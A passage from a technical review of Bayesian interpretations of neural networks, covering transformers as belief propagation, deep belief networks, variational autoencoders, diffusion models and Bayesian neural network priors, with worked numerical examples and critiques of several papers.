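The theory also predicts that an ordinary classifier trained only on class labels will learn about nuisance variables such as position and pose, because it implicitly infers them. Patel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on computer-rendered objects such as cars and cats, and found that a linear readout of its layers could recover a significant amount of information about these variables. The network needed more layers to separate the variables when more of them varied. But position and lighting already affect the pixels, so a comparison with an untrained network would help show how much of this information comes from training.

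Other predictions of the model matched earlier findings. An image that excites a class unit as strongly as possible should contain the object several times in different poses, as images that other researchers had already published do. The model also offers reasons for known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with transparent objects. The prior on the switches favours patches with few causes, but a transparent object and its background both contribute to the same pixels.

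### Layers as Gibbs distributions

Lan and Barner's *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning* assigns a Gibbs distribution to each layer of an existing network. In a Gibbs distribution, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E), where E is the energy of the state. A softmax output is an example, with the negative of each weighted sum as the energy of a class. Lan and Barner extend this to hidden layers by treating the negative output of each hidden unit as an energy.

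If two hidden units output 2 and 0 for some input, the corresponding probabilities are proportional to e² and e⁰, which gives 88% and 12%. Any list of numbers can be turned into a distribution this way, including the outputs of an untrained layer, so further argument or evidence is needed to show that the distribution describes the data.

Lan and Barner next note that each layer depends only on the one before. Writing Fi for the random variable of layer i and FY for the output, they get

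q(F1) q(F2|F1) … q(FY|FI)

and describe the network as a Bayesian hierarchical model. In an ordinary network, though, these are again distributions that put all their probability on a single value. Lan and Barner then divide the chain into two parts. The early layers form a prior q(X), and the remaining layers form a likelihood q(Y|X).

This proposal uses these terms in an unusual way. Its prior is a distribution over images, which the network observes, whereas the prior in the spam filter was a distribution over the unknown class. Multiplying q(X) by q(Y|X) gives the joint distribution of images and labels for any network.

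The factorisation holds wherever one puts the boundary between the two parts, and moving the boundary leaves the network's outputs, loss and gradients unchanged. Lan and Barner concede that there is no clear boundary. In their experiments they place it by hand after the first convolutional layer, arguing that the pooling layer that follows discards too much of the information needed to model the input.

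Their evidence comes from 20,000 synthetic images of digits, with pixel values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1,024. For a test image, the KL divergence between this Gaussian and a histogram of the first layer's outputs was 0.83, against 0.62 for the image's own pixels. They also compared two networks that differed only in the number of filters in the second convolutional layer. The network with 60 filters had a lower divergence in its first layer than the one with 36 (0.94 against 1.59), and a lower test error. They conclude that the 60-filter network learned a better prior, which regularised the rest of the network.

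But a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. Shuffling them would destroy the digit but leave the histogram unchanged, so a layer can match the Gaussian without learning what digits look like. Lan and Barner also trained a network on random labels. It fitted the training set perfectly and failed on the test set, but they count this as good generalisation because the first layer still matched the Gaussian. Under that definition, even a very high test error can't be evidence against the theory.

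### Transformers as belief propagation

A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of numbers. In each layer, attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions for each position, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) interprets the vectors as beliefs about yes-or-no variables, with attention gathering the beliefs of neighbouring variables and the feed-forward network combining them.

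The combination rule is the addition of log odds that appeared in the spam filter. Suppose two independent sources give probabilities m0 and m1 for the same proposition, starting from even odds. The combined probability is

m0 m1 / [m0 m1 + (1−m0)(1−m1)] = sigmoid(logit m0 + logit m1)

where logit m is log[m/(1−m)]. In an example from Coppola, the belief that Jack likes Jill is 0.8 and the belief that Jill likes Jack is 0.4, so the belief that they date is 0.73. Coppola describes a transformer layer as a logical AND (attention) followed by an OR (the feed-forward network). If the two likings are independent, the probability of both is 0.32 and the probability of at least one is 0.88. The rule gives neither number, because it treats the likings as two separate pieces of evidence about the date.

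The general form of the update adds weights and a bias:

sigmoid(w0 logit m0 + w1 logit m1 + b)

Coppola's broadest theorem is that a forward pass of any transformer with units of this form, whatever its weights, performs a round of weighted belief propagation on an implicit factor graph. A factor graph records which variables are linked and how strongly. This one has a variable for each token position. The attention scores determine its links, and w0, w1 and b determine their strengths. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the two computations are the same by construction.

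The theorem is true, but its definitions rule out very little. Suppose w0 = w1 = −1 and b = 0. If two neighbours each give a proposition a 90% chance, the unit returns 1.2%, whereas the correct combination is 98.8%. Under the theorem's definitions this is still belief propagation, on a graph where each neighbour's belief in the proposition is evidence against it. A network with random weights also has an implicit graph. Since nothing ties the graph to the data, the theorem holds whether a network infers well or badly.

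Coppola anticipates the objection that the graph is simply the transformer under another name, and replies that the match between the transformer's parts and the steps of belief propagation is informative because nobody designed transformers as belief propagation. This argument would be stronger if the graph stayed fixed while the observations changed, as an ordinary Bayesian network does. But attention scores depend on the input, so every new text produces a new graph. Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights, so successive rounds of belief propagation take place on different graphs.

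Weighted belief propagation also differs from the textbook algorithm because it multiplies log odds by a weight instead of passing each message through a table describing the link. Suppose a table favours agreement between two variables by 3 to 1. A belief of 0.8 in one variable then gives a message of 0.65 to the other, a belief of 0.9 gives 0.70, and certainty gives only 0.75. Multiplying log odds by a weight has no such ceiling, and no single weight gives both 0.65 and 0.70, since the first requires a weight of 0.45 and the second requires 0.39.

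### Exact posteriors and the weights they require

Two further theorems concern particular weights. In the exactness theorem, Coppola constructs weights with which a transformer performs belief propagation exactly. If the graph is a tree, the beliefs equal the true posterior probabilities after enough passes for messages to cross it, because the messages that reach a variable come from separate branches and share no evidence. On a graph with loops, the same evidence can arrive twice, like the duplicated word in the spam filter. Coppola ran belief propagation itself, not a transformer, on 500 small graphs with one or two loops, and the average error was at most 0.004 for each type of graph.

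The update rule as Coppola defines it fits poorly with this theorem, because it combines the neighbours' beliefs without using the tables on the links. Every belief starts at 0.5, and two beliefs of 0.5 combine to 0.5, so no belief would ever change. But if a table gives weight 7 to both variables being true and weight 1 to each of the other three cases, each variable is true with probability 0.8.

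An anonymous reader, in a discussion reproduced by Qiksolve, offers a possible explanation. The reader says the Lean code states several central steps as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, including the claim that the feed-forward network computes the Bayesian update. If this is right, Lean has checked that exactness follows from those steps, but not the steps themselves.

The uniqueness theorem runs in the opposite direction. If a sigmoid transformer returns exact posteriors for all inputs, its weights must be w0 = w1 = 1 and b = 0. The feed-forward half of the argument is short. The unit has to satisfy

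w0 logit m0 + w1 logit m1 + b = logit m0 + logit m1

for every m0 and m1. Setting both to 0.5 makes all the logits zero, so b = 0. Varying m0 alone then gives w0 = 1, and varying m1 gives w1 = 1. This theorem does constrain the network. Together with the general theorem, it implies that almost every transformer that counts as a Bayesian network under the general theorem fails to compute exact posteriors.

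Coppola concludes that a transformer with these weights cannot hallucinate on a tree-structured knowledge base, because its inference there is exact. The paper defines a hallucination as any belief that differs from the correct posterior given the knowledge base. By this definition, a transformer that repeats a false entry from the knowledge base is not hallucinating.

All of these theorems assume a sigmoid unit that receives the logits of its neighbours' beliefs. A standard feed-forward network receives the beliefs themselves. With weights of 1 and no bias, two neutral beliefs of 0.5 would give sigmoid(1), or 0.73, but the correct answer is 0.5. A hidden layer could learn to approximate the logits, but the network would no longer match belief propagation exactly. Most networks use rectified linear units instead of sigmoids, and Coppola describes these rectified units as compatible with belief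 propagation but not identical to it.

In the paper's training experiment, a transformer with rectified linear units and about 5,000 parameters learned to predict the posteriors of random two-variable graphs with an average error of 0.00075. The training labels were the exact posteriors, so the result shows that a small transformer can learn this function from examples. Coppola acknowledges that it does not show that the network's internal values are the quantities in the proof.

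### A theorem with a condition attached

Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, does not claim that every transformer is Bayesian. The theorem applies only if the transformer's update satisfies a condition called Bayes joint semantics, in which case the update equals the posterior. Write θ for the unknown, o for the observation and u(θ|o) for the update. For discrete variables, the condition is

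p(o) u(θ|o) = p(o|θ) p(θ)

Dividing both sides by p(o) gives Bayes' rule. In the one-word spam filter, half of all messages contain the word, and 40% of all messages both contain the word and are spam. The condition therefore requires 0.5u = 0.4, so u = 0.8. Since the assumption already contains the conclusion, the mathematical work is in extending this step to continuous variables, where p(o) can be zero for each individual observation. In that case, the update equals the posterior except on a set of observations with total probability zero.

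This step uses no property of transformers. Yang points out that the result holds at any depth, and it would also hold for a lookup table. The abstract describes the forward computation as equivalent to a posterior update, but the theorem concerns an update that Yang adds as a separate component. In the definitions, the parts of the transformer, from the input through attention to the final readout, make up p(o|θ), which goes from the unknown to the output. The update goes from the output back to the unknown.

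Yang says that whether any trained transformer meets the condition is an empirical question, and that proving it for standard attention is a substantial open problem. The only theorem about attention itself is that softmax weights are positive and add up to one, which is also true before training. Still, a network can fail the condition. On a task with a known prior and likelihood, researchers can compare a network's answers with the correct posterior, as the experiments on trained transformers in a later section do.

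### Does the correspondence rule anything out?

A correspondence between networks and Bayesian models is informative if it constrains the weights or predicts something about the network. The spam filter meets this standard because its weights must equal particular functions of the word frequencies, which anyone can check by counting words. Coppola's general theorem does not, since every choice of weights satisfies it. The uniqueness theorem meets the standard, and Coppola also lists patterns to look for in trained transformers, such as attention heads that pick out positions by matching a single index.

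Before the discriminative relaxation, the rendering model predicts that if the switches have equal priors, plotting each filter's bias against the squared length of its weights will give points on a line with slope −σ²/2. A trained network whose points did not lie near such a line would be evidence against the model. The relaxation removes this prediction in order to match ordinary networks. It keeps the form of the layers and the weaker prediction that they carry information about position and pose.

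Griffiths and colleagues argue that a Bayesian account does not need a layer-by-layer match. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level the procedure, and the implementation level the physical machinery. Bayesian models belong to the first level and neural networks to the other two, so both descriptions can be true of one system, just as aerodynamics and the anatomy of feathers both help to explain a bird's flight. The descriptions only have to be compatible, meaning that the procedure must come reasonably close to the ideal solution.

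A computational-level description can make predictions without mentioning layers. Griffiths and colleagues discuss GPT-4, a language model from 2023. If an answer's frequency in ordinary text acts as a prior, GPT-4 should do better when the correct answer is common, even on tasks with a single right answer. GPT-4 counted letters correctly more often when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 appears in text over four times as often as 29.

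This argument faces a similar objection, since a researcher can find some prior to fit almost any pattern of answers. Griffiths and colleagues also suggest treating systematic departures from the ideal as approximations made with limited resources, which makes the account even harder to refute. The letter-counting prediction avoids this problem because anyone can measure how often numbers appear in text without looking at GPT-4's answers. But it concerns only the model's behaviour, and is equally consistent with a network whose layers have no probabilistic meaning.

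## Networks whose hidden units are random variables

In the previous section, we started from an existing network and looked for a probability model to match it. We can instead write down a hierarchical model first and use neural networks to set the distributions inside it. The hidden layers are then latent variables by design. The difficult part is inferring their distribution from the data, which we must do at least approximately for the model to be useful.

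### Sigmoid belief networks

Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, studied an early example, the sigmoid belief network. Its units take the value 0 or 1 and have a fixed order. Each unit switches on at random, with a probability that depends on the units before it:

P(si=1 | earlier units) = sigmoid(bi + Σj<i wij sj)

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete setting of the units. With two hidden layers above the data x, the product is

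P(x,h1,h2) = P(x|h1) P(h1|h2) P(h2)

This is the general form of a hierarchical model, so sampling takes a single pass from the top layer down to the data.

The order of the units determines which questions are easy to answer. In Neal's example of a medical diagnosis network, if the symptoms come first, then the hidden units, then the diseases, a single forward pass samples a diagnosis for a given set of symptoms. The earlier section on the forward pass used the same arrangement, with arrows running from the input to the prediction. If the diseases come first, the arrows match the direction of causation, but inferring the diseases from the symptoms means reasoning against the arrows. Neal points out that the arrows express probabilities and need not correspond to real influences.

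Inferring the hidden units from the data is hard because they are no longer independent once we have seen the data. Neal uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws the hidden units one at a time, each from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After enough steps, the states are samples from the posterior, but it is hard to know how many steps are enough.

### Explaining away

Hinton's *UCL Tutorial on Deep Belief Nets* illustrates the problem with an example of an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A house can jump because of an earthquake or because a truck hits it. Each cause has a bias of −10, so it is e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely to be off than on. The jump has a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 from each cause. With one cause, the total input is 0 and the house jumps half the time. With no cause it almost never jumps, and with both it almost always does.

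To find the posterior after a jump, multiply the prior odds of each combination by the probability of a jump, then divide by the total:

| Earthquake | Truck | Prior odds × P(jump) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 × e^−20 | 0.00005 |
| yes | no | e^−10 × 0.5 | 0.49995 |
| no | yes | e^−10 × 0.5 | 0.49995 |
| yes | yes | e^−20 × 1 | 0.00005 |

(Hinton's slides give 0.0001 for the first and last rows, about twice the exact value.) The causes are independent until we observe the jump, after which they are almost perfectly anticorrelated. Learning that there was an earthquake removes nearly all the reason to believe in the truck, so Pearl calls this explaining away.

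Two sigmoid units that each take the jump as input could both output 0.5, the correct probability of each cause considered separately. But multiplying these probabilities, as if the causes were independent, would give a 25% chance that both occurred, about 5,500 times too high.

Gibbs sampling handles the correlation correctly in principle, but slowly. If the current state is "earthquake, no truck", each visit to either unit has a probability of about 0.00009 of changing that unit. The simulation would stay with one explanation for about 11,000 visits before switching to the other, even though the two are equally probable.

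### Deep belief networks

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) looked for a model in which explaining away doesn't occur. If u is the total input to the jump unit, the probability of a jump is e^u/(1+e^u). The numerator splits into one factor per cause, so it is the denominator that ties the two causes together. If the prior over the causes contained an extra factor of (1+e^u), the denominator would cancel and the causes would be independent in the posterior. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior.

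In the house example, a complementary prior with the same weights and biases is strange because it puts about 50% on neither event and 50% on an earthquake and a truck together. If the house jumps, both causes are almost certain. This posterior is easy to compute, but it comes from a different model than the original.

The restricted Boltzmann machine has a prior of this kind built in. It is an undirected model with one visible layer, one hidden layer, and no connections within a layer. Given the visible units, each hidden unit is on with probability sigmoid(aj + Σ Wij vi), independently of the others, so one layer of an ordinary sigmoid network computes the hidden units' exact posterior probabilities. Hinton and colleagues prove that the machine is equivalent to an infinitely deep sigmoid belief network in which every layer uses the same weights. The hidden units of this network learn from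 the data, unlike those of the infinite tree in the earlier section.

A deep belief network puts a restricted Boltzmann machine on top of a sigmoid belief network. Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Learning Deep Generative Models*, gives the joint distribution for L hidden layers as

P(v,h1,…,hL) = P(v|h1) … P(hL−2|hL−1) P(hL−1,hL)

Training goes one layer at a time:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the data.
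2. Freeze its weights, and use them to draw hidden values for every training example.
3. Train a second machine on those hidden values as if they were data, and repeat.

If the second machine starts from the transposed weights of the first, improving it is guaranteed to raise the probability of the training data. Salakhutdinov notes that for deeper layers the guarantee applies only to a lower bound on that probability. In practice, researchers usually passed the probabilities upwards instead of random draws, which makes the upward pass exactly the forward pass of a deterministic sigmoid network. This version has no guarantee, though Salakhutdinov reports that it works well.

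In this case, an ordinary forward pass is approximate inference in a hierarchical model, and the network's weights come from that model. Fine-tuning the network on labels alone weakens the match, because the weights no longer have to fit the generative model.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits, using a network with three hidden layers and roughly 1.7 million weights. It misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images. The best networks trained by backpropagation without built-in knowledge of images misclassified 1.5%, and a support vector machine, a leading method at the time, misclassified 1.4%. In another experiment, described in Hinton's slides, layer-by-layer training before backpropagation cut the error of a convolutional network from 0.49% to 0.39%.

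These results helped revive interest in deep networks, but the method has fallen out of use. Rectified linear units, better starting weights and larger labelled datasets made it possible to train deep networks from scratch. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, the five-layer convolutional network trained from scratch had a lower error than the deep belief network, although the convolutional architecture encodes knowledge about images.

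### Variational autoencoders

Deep belief networks avoid hard posteriors by restricting the model. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, instead allow any smooth model and train a second network to approximate its posterior. Their variational autoencoder generates data by drawing a vector z from a standard normal prior p(z) and passing it through a neural network, the decoder, which outputs the parameters of a distribution p(x|z) over the data. The second network, called the encoder or recognition network, takes x and returns a mean and a variance for each element of z. These define a Gaussian q(z|x) that approximates the true posterior p(z|x).

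The encoder and decoder are both deterministic functions, and the random quantity is the latent variable z between them. The encoder's outputs are parameters of a belief about z because the model defines them that way.

Maximising log p(x) directly would require averaging over every possible z. The alternative is a lower bound, which takes three lines to derive. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, we can average it over q without changing it:

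log p(x) = Eq[log p(x,z) − log p(z|x)]
= Eq[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + Eq[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]
= bound + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term, usually called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), can't exceed log p(x). Raising the ELBO improves the model, the approximation to the posterior, or both.

In the house example, the log probability of a jump is −10.00. An approximate posterior that treats the causes as independent and gives each a probability of 50% has a bound of −13.96. The best independent approximation gives one cause a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, which raises the bound to −10.69. Independent approximations, including the Gaussian in a standard variational autoencoder, can't represent explaining away.

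Splitting p(x,z) into p(x|z) p(z) gives the form that programmers use:

bound = Eq[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the data, and the second penalises codes that are far from the prior. As a small example, suppose z has a standard normal prior, x equals z plus normal noise of variance 1, and we observe x = 2. This is the partial-pooling calculation with equal variances, so the true posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and log p(x) is −2.27.

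| Encoder output (mean, variance) | Reconstruction term | KL from the prior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 (true posterior) | −1.67 | 0.60 | −2.27 |
| 0, 1 (ignores x) | −3.42 | 0 | −3.42 |
| 2, 0.01 (nearly deterministic) | −0.92 | 3.81 | −4.73 |

The last row has the best reconstruction of x and the worst bound. As the variance shrinks to zero, the bound falls without limit, so this objective rules out a fixed hidden value.

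To train the encoder by gradient descent, Kingma and Welling write the random draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Because ε comes from outside the network, backpropagation can pass through μ and σ. The same encoder is used for every data point, so inference takes one forward pass, whereas the mean-field equations that Saul and colleagues derived for sigmoid belief networks must be iterated for each new input.

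### Many layers of latent variables

A variational autoencoder with one vector z has only one level of latent variables, however many layers its two networks have. To add levels, we give z its own hierarchical prior, p(z1|z2) p(z2|z3) … p(zL), with a neural network setting the mean and variance of each level from the one above. If the encoder draws the top level first, the bound becomes

Eq[log p(x|z)] − Σl Eq[KL(q(zl|levels above, x) ‖ p(zl|levels above))]

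so each level has its own penalty.

The ladder variational autoencoder, which Sønderby and colleagues introduced in 2016, computes q in two sweeps. An upward pass from the data produces an estimate m with variance s² for each unit. A downward pass then brings the prior from the level above, with mean μ and variance τ², and combines the two:

μ + [τ²/(τ²+s²)] (m−μ)

This is the same weight that pulled one school's result towards the population mean. The downward pass also has the role that Lee and Mumford proposed for feedback in the visual cortex.

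*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (2020) reports that adding levels of latent variables to an image model raised the likelihood even when the model's capacity stayed the same. With enough levels, the models beat PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on every benchmark tested. They also used fewer parameters and generated images thousands of times faster, because they don't produce pixels one by one.

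The paper also points out that an autoregressive model such as the PixelCNN is a special case of a hierarchical variational autoencoder. In this case, the autoencoder has one latent variable per pixel, the encoder copies each pixel into its variable, and the decoder copies it back. The prior predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, just as the autoregressive model does. By the same construction, a language model that predicts one token at a time is a hierarchical latent-variable model, but its latent variables are copies of the tokens, so there is nothing hidden to infer.

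### When upper layers go unused

Adding levels to the formula does not guarantee that the trained model will use them. In the small example, x equals z plus noise, so over all values of z it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. A decoder that ignored z and always predicted this distribution would give every x the same probability as before. The true posterior would then equal the prior, so the encoder could return the prior and the KL penalty would be zero. The bound at x = 2 would again be −2.27, so the objective can be equally high whether or not the model uses z. If the model uses z and its encoder is even slightly inaccurate, its bound is lower than that of the model that ignores z.

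This outcome is called posterior collapse, and upper levels are especially prone to it. If z2 feeds only one variable, z1, a wider distribution for z1 can replace z2 entirely. An upper variable is useful when it feeds many variables below and explains why they vary together, as the population mean did for the eight schools. Mohamed observes in *A Statistical View of Deep Learning (VI)* that levels far from the data have little effect on it and stay close to their priors, so learning them takes a lot of data.

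The start of training makes matters worse. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain that an untrained decoder gains little from z, while the KL penalty applies in full. The encoder therefore moves towards the prior, and the decoder has no reason to start using a code that carries no information. They describe two remedies:

- **Annealing** multiplies the KL penalty by a weight that rises slowly from 0 to 1, so that the decoder learns to use z before the penalty takes full effect.
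- **Free bits** sets a minimum charge for each group of latent variables. If the minimum is 0.5 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), a group that carries 0.02 nats pays the same as one that carries 0.5, so it has nothing to gain by carrying less.

The ladder design also helps, because each level gets its own estimate from the data instead of a noisy sample of the level below. Computing each level's KL term shows whether that level has collapsed. If the term is zero for every input, the level is still random, but the data provide no information about it, as with a single copy in the infinite tree. A 40-level model with 30 collapsed levels is in effect a 10-level model.

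### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which have since overtaken very deep variational autoencoders in image generation, avoid the problem by not training the recognition process at all. They corrupt an image x in T small steps. In each step, the fixed process shrinks the current values slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

q(zt|zt−1) = Normal(√(1−βt) zt−1, βt), with z0 = x

The generative model runs in the opposite direction. It starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each level:

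p(x,z1,…,zT) = p(x|z1) p(z1|z2) … p(zT−1|zT) p(zT)

A diffusion model has the hierarchical form from the beginning of the report, with the noisy images as latent variables. Its training objective comes from the same lower bound, but q has no parameters to learn. In this sense, it is exactly a hierarchical variational autoencoder with a fixed encoder.

Suppose a pixel has the value 2 and every β is 0.5, far larger than in practice. After one step, the pixel has mean 1.41 and variance 0.5. After ten steps, it has mean 0.06 and variance 0.999, almost the same as for any other starting value. The top level's KL divergence from the prior is only 0.002 nats, so this level has collapsed, by design. The levels below can't collapse, because the noise schedule fixes how much each one depends on the image.

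At each level, the bound compares the network's denoising step with the posterior q(zt−1|zt,x), whose mean is another precision-weighted average. If z2 is 0 in the example, the original pixel gives an estimate of 1.41 for z1, with variance 0.5, and z2 gives an estimate of 0, with variance 1. Their weighted average is 0.94. If the pixel had been −2, the average would have been −0.94. The network receives z2 but not x, so the best mean it can give is the average of these posterior means over all the images that could have produced z2.

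Here the true distribution of z1 given z2 could have two peaks, which a single Gaussian would fit badly. When each forward step adds only a little noise, the reverse step is close to Gaussian, which is why diffusion models use many levels, often a thousand in training.

The hierarchy is exact, but its levels differ from those of the schools model. Each latent variable is a noisy copy of the image with as many numbers, and none is designed to represent an object's identity or pose. One network usually serves all levels and receives the level's number as an extra input. Most developers reweight the terms of the bound to get better-looking images, so they generally no longer minimise the bound itself.

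### Distributions for the latent variables, single values for the weights

In the schools model, the eight school effects and their population mean and variance were all unknown. In a variational autoencoder, each image has a latent code, which corresponds to a school effect, and all the images share decoder weights, which correspond to the population parameters. Training gives each code a posterior distribution but each weight only a single value. Statisticians would call this empirical Bayes, as in Raj's model of raters.

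Kingma and Welling (2013) use variational inference for the hidden variables z and maximum likelihood or MAP estimation for the weights. Their experiments include a small weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. In an appendix, they derive a bound for the case in which the weights also have a posterior, but they leave the experiments to future work. Neal likewise fits the weights of sigmoid belief networks by maximum likelihood, and warns that this overfits when there are few training examples relative to the number of weights. Diffusion models also combine random hidden variables with point estimates of the weights.

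The posterior over z therefore leaves out part of the uncertainty. Suppose that in the small example x equals wz plus noise, with w learned from data. After observing x = 2, the posterior variance of z is 0.5 if w is 1, and 0.2 if w is 2. If the training data were compatible with both values, a full Bayesian treatment would average over them. A variational autoencoder gives the variance for the single w it learned.

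*Deep Exponential Families* (Ranganath, Tang and colleagues, 2014) treats both the latent variables and the weights as random. Each latent variable comes from a standard family of distributions, such as the Poisson or gamma, and a weighted sum of the layer above determines its parameter. When the latent variables are binary, the model is a sigmoid belief network. The weights also have priors, and the inference method approximates a posterior over both the weights and the latent variables.

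They fitted a three-layer version to the word counts of 166,000 *New York Times* articles. The lowest layer grouped words into topics, and the second grouped topics. One unit in the third layer, which they labelled "Government", connected to groups for the judiciary, the legislature and the executive. Across their experiments on text, models with more than one layer predicted better than models with one. However, the approximate posterior treats the latent variables as independent, so it can't represent explaining away, a limitation it shares with the encoder in a standard variational autoencoder.

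## Networks whose weights are random variables

A Bayesian neural network reverses the arrangement in a variational autoencoder. Its hidden layers compute ordinary fixed functions, and its weights have a prior and a posterior. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, writes the model in two lines, where the symbol ~ means "has the distribution":

w ~ p(w)
y = f(x; w) + noise

Here f is the network and w is the set of all its weights and biases. One draw of w applies to every input, whereas an autoencoder has a new code for each image. Every training example is therefore evidence about the same w, and the posterior over w generally narrows as data accumulate.

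Predictions are averages over draws from the posterior. *SoU-RHS* (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel, 2026) uses 100 draws, so each prediction takes 100 forward passes.

### A prior over weights is a prior over functions

Each setting of a network's weights defines a function, so drawing weights from the prior gives a random function. For example, if f(x) = wx and w has a standard normal prior, the draws are straight lines through the origin, most with slopes between −2 and 2.

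*Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (Habscheid and Glaubitz, 2026) uses a single tanh unit to show what hidden layers add. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The unit computes a·tanh(w(x−ξ)), which changes mostly within an interval around ξ about 4/|w| wide. This interval is two units wide when |w| = 2, but only 0.04 wide when |w| = 100, so the change looks like a jump. A weight with |w| > 100 is practically impossible under a standard normal prior, but about one weight in 160 is that large under a standard Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with much heavier tails. Gaussian weights therefore tend to give smooth functions, while Cauchy weights give functions with occasional jumps.

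A weight prior can also imply unintended beliefs about the function. A unit with weight w and bias b changes at ξ = −b/w. If the weights are heavy-tailed and the biases have a separate distribution, the largest weights make this ratio small, so the sharpest jumps cluster near x = 0. Habscheid and Glaubitz correct this by giving each unit's weights and bias a common random variance, which cancels in the ratio. In one of their settings, the density of first-layer jumps at the centre of [−1, 1] is only 1.25 times the density at the ends.

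The translation gets harder with depth. In a chain of ten layers, each with one linear unit and no bias, the output is x times the product of ten weights. If the weights are standard normal, the product has a variance of 1, the same as a single weight, but its median absolute value is about 0.002, against 0.67 for a single weight. The prior puts most of its probability on nearly flat lines and a little on very steep ones. Chang reports more generally that a unit's prior distribution has heavier tails the deeper the unit lies. Wide layers average much of the effect away, as the next section explains.

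### The level above the weights

A network with a fixed Gaussian prior on its weights has only one level of unknowns, even if it has 100 layers, because the weights of different layers are independent under the prior. A linear regression has no hidden layers, but it has two levels of unknowns if the prior variance of its coefficients is unknown.

That variance, τ², is the natural candidate for a second level. David MacKay's evidence framework, from the early 1990s, chooses the value of τ² that gives the training data the highest marginal likelihood. Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed, gives each input its own variance, shared by all the weights on connections from that input.

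Suppose, as a simplification, that the data provide a separate noisy estimate of each weight, with noise variance 1. The four weights leaving one input have estimates of 3, −2, 1 and −2, with a mean square of 4.5. Noise accounts for 1 of this, so the best prior variance τ² is 3.5, and the posterior mean multiplies each estimate by 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The weights leaving another input have estimates of 0.5, −1, 0.8 and −0.6, with a mean square of 0.56. This is less than the 1 expected from noise alone, so the best τ² is 0 and the network ignores the input. This is partial pooling with weights in place of schools and a population mean fixed at zero. It is also empirical Bayes, because each τ² is estimated as a single value instead of being given a distribution.

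Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Net GLM and GLMM*, similarly use the marginal likelihood to set the amount of shrinkage for groups of weights. They also build a network for repeated measurements of the same people, which is even closer to the schools model. Everyone shares the hidden layers, but person i has output weights β + αi, where αi is normal with mean zero and a covariance learned from the data. Someone with few measurements therefore gets predictions close to those for the average person.

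The horseshoe prior goes further and gives the scales their own distributions. In the version for networks, each weight entering a unit has the prior

w ~ Normal(0, τ²ν²)

where τ belongs to the unit and ν to the whole layer. Both have a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a Cauchy, which has most of its probability near zero but, with scale 1, a 6% chance of a value above 10. A small ν pulls the whole layer towards zero, and a large τ lets one unit escape. As *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) points out, the same scale multiplies all the weights entering a unit, so they shrink together.

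The horseshoe prior gets its name from the fraction of each estimate that it removes. In the first input above, this fraction was 0.22 for every weight. For a single weight with its own half-Cauchy scale, and a shared scale equal to the measurement noise, the fraction has a 20% chance of being below 0.1 and a 20% chance of being above 0.9. Its density is shaped like a horseshoe, so the prior tends to shrink a weight either very little or almost to zero.

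Weights that escape shrinkage have almost no regularisation, so researchers usually add a cap c and replace the combined scale s = τν with the square root of c²s²/(c²+s²). With c = 2, a scale of 10 falls to 1.96, while a scale of 0.1 hardly changes. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) adds another level. It gives each unit a variance budget and divides it among the incoming weights in random proportions, so a larger share for one weight leaves less for the others.

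### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Computing the exact posterior requires integrating over all the weights at once, which is infeasible for almost any network. The main approximations keep different features of the posterior, as a model with two weights shows. Let y = w1x1 + w2x2 plus noise of variance 0.1, with standard normal priors on the weights and one training example in which both inputs equal 1. The example constrains the sum of the weights but gives no information about their difference. Each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.72, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.91.

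Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Give the puck a random push.
2. Simulate its slide in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient of the log posterior over the full dataset.
3. Move to the end point with probability min(1, e^−Δ), where Δ is the change in total energy caused by simulation error, and otherwise stay put. With Δ = 0.1, the probability of moving is 90%.

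If the simulation runs for long enough, the positions are draws from the true posterior, whatever its shape. But the method needs a lot of computation. Chang notes that every iteration uses all the data and that the number of iterations needed grows very quickly in high dimensions. Arnstad and colleagues sample a network with 193 weights and biases using the No-U-Turn Sampler, a variant that sets the length of each slide automatically. They run four chains, each with 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 draws. By comparison, Wilson gives 30 million parameters as an example of the size of a modern network.

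A chain that stops too early can be badly wrong. Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, took only 100 draws with the same sampler, on data they deliberately left unscaled. On one of their six datasets, the sampler's typical error was 3,353, compared with 0.06 for the Laplace approximation described below.

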